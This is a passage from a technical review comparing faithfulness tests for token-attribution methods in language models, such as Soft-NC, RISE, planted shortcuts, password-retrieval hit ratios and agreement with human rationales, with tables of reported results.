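Higher Soft-NS and Soft-NC scores are better. Suppose a model chooses between two words and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original prompt and 0.5 each on the all-zero input. Then $H_0$ is 0.32. If keeping the high-scored tokens gives 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.10 and Soft-NS is 0.69. If removing them gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.26 and Soft-NC is 0.79. Soft-NC can exceed 1, because removing some tokens may change the output more than removing all of them. For example, if removing the high-scored tokens gave 0.3 and 0.7, Soft-NC would be 1.43.

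The Hellinger distance doesn't require a target word, so it suits open-ended text. But it doesn't account for meaning, so moving probability from "awful" to "terrible" counts as much as moving it from "awful" to "superb".

Soft masking is supposed to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates. Some versions blank individual dimensions of an embedding, but Huang and Chan's formula uses one draw per token, so each masked input is a text with whole tokens blanked. Averaging over many draws makes the result depend on the sizes of the scores, but it doesn't make any single input more natural. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the masked embeddings may still differ from those of ordinary text.

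### Correcting for the number of words kept

The sufficiency test keeps more tokens for a method with higher average scores, whether or not they are the right ones. Huang and Chan measured this on IMDb film reviews with a Llama model. One of the methods, DeepLIFT, is gradient-based and compares each internal value with its value on a reference input.

| Scores | Expected number of tokens kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
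|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores beat six of the seven real methods on Soft-NS, and the ranking follows the number of tokens kept almost exactly. This is strong evidence that the uncorrected Soft-NS depends more on how many tokens a method keeps than on how good its attributions are. The case against Soft-NC is weaker in this table, because random scores and Integrated Gradients both got 0.005 even though random scores removed about 80 tokens and Integrated Gradients only 18.

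To correct the bias, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each method and text so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed share π:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where *m* is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 have an average of 0.42. If π is 0.6, α has to be ½, because the square roots are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. In π-Soft-NC, π is the expected share of tokens removed, not kept.

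A score of zero stays zero whatever the power, so a method that gives half the tokens a score of zero can't reach a share above one half without further adjustment.

### Gradient and perturbation methods across five tasks

Huang and Chan applied the corrected measures to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models output a label for three datasets: IMDb reviews, single review sentences from SST2, and BoolQ's yes/no questions about passages. They generate longer text for the other two, answering questions about why something happened in a story (TellMeWhy) and continuing a biography from its first two sentences (WikiBio). Huang and Chan tested the prediction of the label word for labels, and for longer texts they tested every fifth generated token and averaged the results.

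Averaged over the two models and the datasets of each type, the areas under the curves are:

| Method | Sufficiency, labels | Sufficiency, text | Comprehensiveness, labels | Comprehensiveness, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Gradient times input | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
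| Grad-ELLM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| ReAGent | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

No method was clearly best on sufficiency. For labels, the leading methods differed only slightly. For generated text, saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were the top four methods on both models, though their order differed.

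Value Zeroing shows how much the type of task can matter. On comprehensiveness, it came last for labels and first for generated text on both models. Single datasets contribute much of this reversal, which limits how general it is. Value Zeroing's lead on text comes from WikiBio, while on TellMeWhy it tied for first on one model and came fifth on the other. Its poor average for labels on one of the models is due entirely to BoolQ.

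BoolQ distorts the averages because on that model its comprehensiveness values range from 1.56 to 2.40, while those for the two review datasets range from 0.29 to 0.44. The BoolQ values may be higher because the model's output on an all-zero input happens to be close to its normal answer, which makes the divisor $H_0$ small. Grad-ELLM has a clear lead on that model, but without BoolQ it drops to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. On the other model, it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003.

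Without BoolQ, the comprehensiveness test is also of little use for judging attributions of labels. On the two review datasets, random scores averaged 0.40 over both models, and only Grad-ELLM beat that, by a tiny margin. Huang and Chan found a related weakness on SST2 with Llama, where most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept between 50% and 65% of the tokens. On comprehensiveness, some methods beat random scores once the test removed 60% or more. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task at all or the methods rank the wrong tokens highest.

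On both models, ReAGent did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness for generated text. But it was probably at a disadvantage because, to save time, Huang and Chan limited each search to 32 steps, far fewer than Zhao and Shan had needed, and averaged two searches instead of three. Even with the limit, ReAGent took 17.5 seconds per IMDb review on Llama, while gradient times input took 0.63 and Value Zeroing took 45.2.

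The results for generated text also changed on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Attention ranked first on both measures for the two text datasets. Value Zeroing fell to sixth of eight on comprehensiveness, and Integrated Gradients came last, below random scores.

A different test of the same property can reverse a ranking on the same data. Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test on the three label datasets, removing tokens in steps of 5% and recording how often the label changed. Value Zeroing had the best average on Llama and the second best on Mistral, although it came last on π-Soft-NC for those datasets.

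The results also depend on whether the model recomputes its attention weights during the test. Normally it recomputes them on the masked input, so both the loss of content and the shift in attention affect the output. Huang and Chan therefore repeated the test with the attention weights fixed at their original values, which leaves mainly the effect of the lost content. Grad-ELLM's rank in average comprehensiveness then fell from first to seventh of nine on one model but stayed first on the other.

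### ContextCite and MExGen

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two measures designed for sentences of a context. The top-*k* drop is comprehensiveness with a log-probability as the target. It removes the *k* highest-scored sentences and measures

$$\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top } k),$$

where *R* is the original response and *C* the context. It says nothing about whether a method scored the remaining sentences well.

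The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the attribution scores together. The analyst draws many random subsets of the context's sentences and measures the probability of the response given each subset. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its sentences' scores, and the LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities. For example, if three sentences have scores of 4, 1 and 0, the response should be most probable with only the first sentence, less probable with only the second and least probable with only the third.

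The LDS favours methods fitted to random subsets. ContextCite gets its scores by fitting a surrogate to contexts with about half the sentences missing, so if the test draws its contexts in the same way, the surrogate is tested on the kind of input it was trained on. Leave-one-out uses only contexts with a single sentence missing. Its scores can correctly predict the effect of single removals and still get a low LDS when several sentences repeat each other.

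Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries and on answers to questions from SQuAD, a dataset with short contexts. They removed the highest-scored parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change (higher is better). The main competitor was PartitionSHAP, an algorithm from the SHAP library that gives clusters of tokens a shared score. They allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many model runs as MExGen's methods used.

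| Dataset and model | Test | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | re-scoring | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | re-scoring | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | re-scoring | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | new answers | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | new answers | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

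C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row of the table. C-LIME's lead was about 37% on XSUM with DistilBart but only 3% to 7% with Flan-UL2, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran through an interface that returned only text. Both the model and the type of test changed, so the table doesn't show which of them caused the difference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state that C-LIME consistently did best, but L-SHAP tied with it in the first row and beat it in the second. Each row used 100 or 200 examples.

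They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare explanations of ten DistilBart summaries. For C-LIME, 55% judged the explanations based on BERTScore more faithful, and 35% chose those based on re-scoring. For L-SHAP, the figures were 60% and 34%. Participants rated C-LIME significantly higher than L-SHAP, but their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly.

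These judgements contradict the automated results for the same model and dataset, where C-LIME and L-SHAP tied and PartitionSHAP was far behind. The participants saw a text, a summary and a heat map but not the model's behaviour, so their answers measure plausibility. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures perception, and the study does not support their suggestion that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss.

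### CAGE and DeltaTrace

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution, which simply sums over output tokens, using the same underlying scores for both. The main test, RISE, replaces the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and re-scores the original output after each replacement. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. They also used MAS, a related measure that accounts for the sizes of the scores.

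CAGE had the smaller area in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third. For Qwen 3 8B, the RISE areas changed as follows, with row attribution first and CAGE second:

| Underlying scores | MorehopQA | Facts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
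| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

MorehopQA contains questions that require several facts to answer. The task in Facts is to repeat some of the statements in the prompt, and Math consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences added. Context length probing replaces sentences, as leave-one-out does here, but measures the change in all the next-token probabilities.

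The results are consistent across models, datasets and underlying methods, which is good evidence that CAGE improves on a simple sum. But they don't show how much of the improvement comes from following paths, because CAGE also drops negative scores and rescales the scores of every output token, and the row attributions do neither.

With CAGE, all three perturbation-based methods beat Integrated Gradients in all eight combinations of model and dataset in the main results. Leave-one-out and context length probing have an advantage because they replace sentences with the same token the test uses. But ReAGent takes its replacements from another language model and did about as well as leave-one-out, so the shared token can't fully explain the difference.

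Integrated Gradients did better on a different measure. Walker and Ewetz knew which sentences in Math were relevant, and measured the percentage of them that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. With CAGE on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this was 64% for Integrated Gradients and 42% for leave-one-out, although leave-one-out had the better RISE area. CAGE beat row attribution on this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons.

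Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite and MExGen, which they say have their own advantages and limitations. It is therefore unclear whether CAGE would beat a linear surrogate that explains the whole response.

Liang and colleagues ran RISE with DeltaTrace and six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples that came with FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the smallest area on 10 of 13 tasks. Its largest leads were on reasoning tasks:

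| Task | Leave-one-out | ReAGent | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MorehopQA | 0.249 | 0.265 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Finding 8 values of one key | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Finding the values of 8 keys | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

FlashTrace won the three tasks that require retrieving the values of several different keys, and its lead grew with the number of keys. The areas were 0.068 and 0.072 for two keys, and 0.352 and 0.429 for eight. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with the running-memory layers mentioned earlier, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks when scored by RISE and on 12 when scored by MAS.

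Neither perturbation-based methods nor methods that need a backward pass are better in general. Liang and colleagues compared attribution methods on 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, including two that need a backward pass, DeltaTrace and AttnLRP. DeltaTrace beat leave-one-out, ReAGent and context length probing on all 13 tasks, but AttnLRP beat leave-one-out on only seven. Perturbation-based methods beat Integrated Gradients in almost all of Walker and Ewetz's tests.

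Part of DeltaTrace's advantage may come from its target score, the log-probability of the full response, because the test measures the probability of that same response.

### Jacobian Scopes and HETA

Liu and colleagues tested Jacobian Scopes on single words within longer texts, using six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The texts came from LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on clues many sentences earlier, and from German-to-English translations in IWSLT2017. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, they replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell.

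For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the paper compares the best of its three scopes with the best baseline, which was either gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The scope was significantly better in ten combinations. Integrated Gradients was significantly better in one, the Gemma-3 4B model on translations, and the remaining result was inconclusive.

Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both baselines in 11 of the 12 combinations. Picking the best of three methods after seeing the results, when a user has to choose beforehand, therefore doesn't inflate the number of wins much. The margins are often small, though. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the combined measure was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens.

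The test measures only the probability of the correct word, yet Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did well without using that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens which shift the whole distribution are also those that likely predictions depend on. The result is more impressive because one might expect the test to favour gradient times input, which estimates the effect of replacing an embedding with zeros. But Liu and colleagues tested no perturbation-based method, and predicting one correct word is closer to classification than to explaining an answer that the model wrote itself.

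Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA consistently beat existing methods on faithfulness and on agreement with human annotations, across several models and datasets. Part of HETA's score is the change in the model's predictions when a token is masked, so it should do well in tests that mask tokens. Pramanik and colleagues also compiled a new benchmark for generated text, so tests by other researchers are especially useful.

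### Comparing authors' tests of their own methods

In each of these tests, the people who ran it had also developed one of the methods:

| Method | Tested by | Measures | Models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | Huang and Chan | π-Soft-NC, π-Soft-NS, deletion and insertion | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Mistral-7B | gradient methods, attention, Value Zeroing, ReAGent |
| ContextCite | Cohen-Wang and colleagues | top-*k* drop, LDS | Llama-3-8B, among others | KernelSHAP, among others |
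| MExGen | Monteiro Paes and colleagues | area under the perturbation curve, user study | DistilBart, Flan-UL2, Flan-T5-Large | PartitionSHAP, LIME |
| CAGE | Walker and Ewetz | RISE, MAS, coverage of relevant sentences | Llama 3 3B and 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B | row attribution with the same scores |
| Jacobian Scopes | Liu and colleagues | fall in log-probability of the correct word | LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, 1B to 4B | Integrated Gradients, gradient times input |
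| HETA | Pramanik and colleagues | faithfulness, agreement with annotators | several | existing attribution methods |
| DeltaTrace | Liang and colleagues | RISE, MAS, share of known evidence found | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | FlashTrace, AttnLRP, leave-one-out and others |

Most of the numbers can't be compared across rows because the measures have different scales and targets. Even the same measure can give different values in different papers. For leave-one-out on MorehopQA with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, Walker and Ewetz reported a RISE area of 0.305, while Liang and colleagues reported 0.249. Both papers reported 0.249 for context length probing, so it looks clearly better than leave-one-out in the first paper and equal to it in the second.

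Tests of the same method can also use different settings. Huang and Chan ran Integrated Gradients with 16 steps, and the tests of CAGE and Jacobian Scopes used 20, near the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary for older networks. On generated text, ReAGent did worse than Integrated Gradients in Huang and Chan's test but usually did better in Walker and Ewetz's. Walker and Ewetz scored whole sentences and used a different model for the replacements.

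Authors usually know best how to configure their own method. Huang and Chan tuned Grad-ELLM's number of layers on the same measures they used to compare it with other methods, while most of the other methods ran with a software library's default settings. This would tend to favour Grad-ELLM, even if unintentionally.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable when only one thing changes, and the comparison of CAGE with row attribution comes close to this. Results unfavorable to a paper's own method also deserve extra weight, because the choice of settings is unlikely to explain them. For example, FlashTrace outperformed DeltaTrace when a prompt asked for several keys, and Integrated Gradients outperformed Jacobian Scopes on translations with Gemma-3 4B.

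## Tests with a known answer and comparisons with human judgement

Researchers can test an attribution method on a task that the model can solve only by using certain tokens. They check that the model solves the task, then see whether those tokens get the highest scores. Unlike in a removal test, they know beforehand which tokens should score highest. They also don't have to alter the text to judge the scores, so unfamiliar inputs can't distort the test itself. But the result depends on whether the model uses the tokens that the researchers had in mind.

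### Planted shortcuts in classifiers

Some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Attribution methods can give contradictory results about whether a model relies on a shortcut like this. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes a film review in which the length of the gradient gives "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names can't confirm or rule this out from such conflicting scores.

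To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted shortcuts of their own. They added artificial tokens such as #0 and #1 to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the labels by one of three rules:

- **Single token.** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

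The new texts made each training set 20% larger. For the rules that involve two tokens, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that its presence alone did not indicate the label.

They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing shortcuts, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in those texts predicted the label, so the first group must have relied on the planted tokens.

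Bastings and colleagues used two measures. Precision is the share of the top *k* tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number of planted tokens. Rank is how far down the ranking a user has to go to find them all. If a method ranks the two tokens of an ordered pair first and fifth, its precision is 50% and its rank is 5. They tested gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME on BERT and an LSTM. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Results could also depend on details such as whether the target was a logit or a probability.

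A planted token is an unusually clear signal because it determines the label regardless of the rest of the text. The procedure also requires training a model specifically for the test. Later tests put the known answer in the prompt instead.

### A password hidden in a long text

Zhang and colleagues built their test from a standard check of whether models can find a fact in a long text. The prompt contains a short system instruction, a long unrelated passage and a question at the end. Somewhere in the passage is the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"', and the question asks for the password. The names are invented, so the model can't answer from memory. Once the model has answered correctly, each attribution method explains the token "Yin", and the researchers compute the hit ratio:

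$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of the instruction, the password sentence and the question}}{\text{total score of all tokens}}.$$

They compared existing methods with their own, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), which learns a score for each token by adjusting the attention it receives. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and TDD works from the model's token distributions. The table gives hit ratios in percent, averaged over different positions of the password:

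| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 1,000 | Mistral-7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient length | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
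| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls sharply once a prompt exceeds about 1,000 tokens, and that existing methods give over 90% of their score to irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. They claim a gain of 10% to 30% for ABO. In their results for a single output token, ABO beats the best existing method by 7.5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt length. But it still gives about 85% of its score to irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens.

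Much of the fall in the hit ratio occurs because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens. The Mistral prompts have about 72 relevant tokens, regardless of passage length. If a method gives each of them a score of 8 and each of the other 9,928 tokens a score of 1, its hit ratio is only 5.5%, even though it ranks every relevant token above every irrelevant one. That is close to AT2's result at 10,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, AT2's hit ratio of 20.4% means that relevant tokens scored only about three times as high as the others on average. AT2 therefore separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer prompt.

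The hit ratio of every method in the table also fell by a smaller factor than the ratio for equal scores on Mistral and on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tested by Zhang and colleagues. The evidence of a collapse is stronger for LLaMA-2, where gradient times input ended up below equal scores at 4,000 tokens, close to the longest input that model can process.

The hit ratio is also higher when scores are more concentrated. Squaring the scores of 8 and 1 raises it from 5.5% to 32% without changing the ranking of the tokens. ABO's penalty term encourages concentrated scores, which may explain part of its lead. Bastings and colleagues' precision measure would not have this problem.

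Another test in the same paper suggests that ABO's ranking is better too. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. After they deleted half the tokens, accuracy was 79.6% with gradient length, 81.2% with AT2, 81.7% with ABO and 45.5% with equal scores. Gradient length identified which half could be deleted almost as well as ABO did, which is hard to reconcile with its hit ratio being close to that of equal scores. After they deleted 95% of the tokens, accuracy was 10.1% with gradient length, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with ABO, so ABO was much better at finding the few tokens that mattered most.

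The hit ratio also counts the instruction and the question as relevant, so a method that gave its entire score to the colon at the end of the prompt would get 100% without finding the password. Reporting the password sentence's share separately would reveal such failures.

### Does unrelated text have no influence?

Zhang and colleagues state that the unrelated passage has zero causal influence on the output. They base this on the test's design, because the passage contains nothing about the password. But a passage can influence the output without containing useful information. If it lowers the probability of "Yin" from 0.99 to 0.80, the model still answers correctly, and a faithful method should give some of the passage's tokens negative scores.

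Such effects are plausible. Several works on long prompts treat irrelevant text as a source of error, including *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), which cites *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The size of the effect in the password test is unknown, and it may be small because finding a password is easy.

An AT2 heat map in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows high scores on punctuation and on function words such as "the" and "of". They see this as evidence that existing methods fail to distinguish tokens that attract attention from tokens that affect the output. That may well be right for many of these tokens, but a model can also store information about the preceding sentence in a full stop, and the prompt's design can't rule this out.

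Deleting the passage, or replacing it with another of the same length, and re-scoring "Yin" would directly measure the passage's influence. Even if the probability did not change, a method that satisfies completeness would only have to give the passage's tokens scores that add up to about zero. Some scores could be positive and others negative, so counting their absolute values as errors would be too strict.

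### One example that settles a rule

The password test requires only copying. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, test whether attributions can identify the example from which a model infers a rule. A short version of one of their prompts is:

- aa → aaaa
- hh → hhhh
- vvv → vvvvv
- i → ?

In the examples with "aa" and "hh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Only the example with "vvv" shows that the rule is to add two, so the answer is "iii", not "ii". An attribution for "iii" should therefore give "vvv" a high score.

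The researchers wrote five tasks of this kind and a simpler one that requires looking up a value listed in the prompt, with 360 questions for each. They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on each task and discarded wrong answers. An example's score was usually the sum of its tokens' scores. They counted how often the decisive example had the highest score and how often it was among the top two, since the model has to compare it with at least one other example. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing would succeed 10% of the time on the first measure and 20% on the second.

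Erasing one example at a time generally worked best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours this method, because the question has no definite answer without the decisive example. Among gradient-based methods, the plain length of the gradient usually did best, and Integrated Gradients did worst on all six tasks. Attention weights generally failed. No method did well on three tasks whose rules depended on properties such as the verb's tense or the use of capital letters.

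Ye and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients fails because the partly blanked prompts along its path no longer represent the same task. The comparison was also uneven. Erasure, gradient length and gradient times input were applied to the probability of the right answer minus that of the answer under the other rule, but Integrated Gradients was applied only to the probability of the right answer. Using the difference for Integrated Gradients too might have improved its results.

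Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, whereas asking the model which example was most informative worked better, most clearly in the lookup task and one of the rule tasks. A method that works on a small model may therefore fail on a larger one from the same family.

Increasing the number of examples had the opposite effect. Ye and colleagues went from 10 to 100 examples for Gemma-2-2B, which lowered the chance that a random guess would rank the decisive example in the top two from 20% to 2%. Gradient-based methods kept their accuracy or improved, while the model's own answers got worse. This differs from the collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe, probably in part because Ye and colleagues measured the decisive example's rank rather than its share of the total score.

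It is surprising that erasure did not find the decisive example every time. To understand why, Ye and colleagues removed that example and recorded how often Gemma-2-2B still gave the right answer:

| Possible rules (A or B) | Right answers if A is correct | Right answers if B is correct | Erasure ranks the decisive example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position or odd letter out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
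| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb or object | 100% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective or capital letters | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In three of the tasks, the model almost always assumed rule A when the prompt didn't show which rule applied, so erasing the decisive example did not change the answer if A was correct. Each rule was correct in half of the questions, so erasure should identify the example about half the time, which matches the results. The last task does not fit this explanation, because the model only mildly preferred one rule and erasure still succeeded just 51% of the time.

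Ye and colleagues treat these cases as a limitation of erasure, but a low score may be correct if the model would have given the same answer without the example. They knew which example a person would need to identify the rule, but not which one the model needed. Bastings and colleagues had avoided this problem by confirming that a model without the shortcut could only guess.

### Agreement with human annotations

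For most real prompts, nobody can prove that a model has to use a particular token, so researchers compare attributions with judgements made by people or other models. Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA against the tokens that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as relevant. The two models disagreed on only about 8% of the candidate tokens. This shows that the labels are consistent, but not that the LLaMA and Qwen models in the test relied on those tokens.

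Other datasets contain human annotations called rationales. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators marked "Five" and "ten" as the reason why "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" contradicts "There are ten children playing". In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared such annotations with attention, saliency, gradient times input and the words that a model named when asked to explain its answer. They also masked the chosen words and counted how often the model's label changed. Before fine-tuning, this masking test was often useless. On e-SNLI, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B never changed their label even when every word was masked.

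After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave these results on e-SNLI, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and on MedicalBios, where the model identifies a medical profession from a biography. Agreement is an F1 score from 0 to 100, and "changed" is the percentage of labels that changed:

| Source of the words | e-SNLI agreement | e-SNLI changed | FEVER agreement | FEVER changed | MedicalBios agreement | MedicalBios changed |
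|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own explanation | 30.0 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 11.3 | 59.8 | 16.1 |
| Attention | 28.6 | 29.7 | 34.8 | 11.3 | 29.6 | 10.7 |
| Saliency | 44.6 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 41.7 | 15.2 |
| Gradient times input | 49.2 | 46.0 | 36.3 | 14.0 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 28.3 | 33.9 | 8.7 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Human annotators | – | 51.0 | – | 18.0 | – | 22.3 |

Across three open models and three datasets, an attribution method agreed best with the annotators in five of the nine model-dataset combinations before fine-tuning and in seven afterwards. The margins on FEVER were small because random words scored 33.9. In the masking test, the best attribution method beat the model's own explanation in all nine combinations after fine-tuning. On e-SNLI, masking the words that Llama-3 and Mistral named changed the label less often than masking random words did.

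Fine-tuning may have put the models' own explanations at a disadvantage, though, by making the models worse at explaining their answers. Training Llama-3 to classify e-SNLI pairs lowered its explanations' agreement with the annotators from 43.1 to 30.0. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not fine-tuned, gave explanations that agreed with the annotators more than any other method did on all three datasets, but its gradients are not available for comparison.

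Brandl and Eberle (2024) reached a different conclusion in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, which they have since extended to newer models, including Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B. They found that the words models named were faithful explanations, while relevance propagation and gradient times input tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens. They did not fine-tune the models. For sentiment and for signs of forced labour in news articles, they asked for an explanation only after a correct answer, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included wrong answers. These differences could explain much of the disagreement, but neither study isolates their effects.

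Agreement with people measures only plausibility. Low agreement doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because a model may depend on formatting tokens and may not use the words that look important to people. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma and Llama 3's explanations of their own outputs correlated with human annotations but did not fully follow the models' decision process.

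On MedicalBios, Llama-3's own explanations agreed with human judgement much better than gradient times input did (59.8 against 46.7), but changed fewer labels. Basu and Chakraborty, who developed the ICE test, likewise found almost no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human rationales.

Agreement with human annotators can still be informative when a separate test shows that the model uses the words they marked. In seven of nine combinations in Fayyaz and colleagues' experiments, masking those words changed the label more often than masking the words selected by any attribution method. The fine-tuned models evidently relied on many of the same words as people, but agreement alone would not have shown this.

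People also disagree with each other about which words matter. Brandl and Eberle's three annotators marked the relevant words in evidence about climate claims, and their average agreement was only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attribution that differs from one annotator's choice may therefore match another's.

### Predicting a model's next answer

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses this test to compare attributions with models' own explanations. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage, from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. A model answered the first question, and GPT-5-mini then predicted its answer to the second, once without an explanation of the first answer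 and once with one.

The attributions came from MExGen, which scores parts of the prompt by changing them. Hong and Roth turned the scores into words with fixed templates, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top-scored sentence. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the evidence as a fluent explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

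| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top-scored sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scored sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
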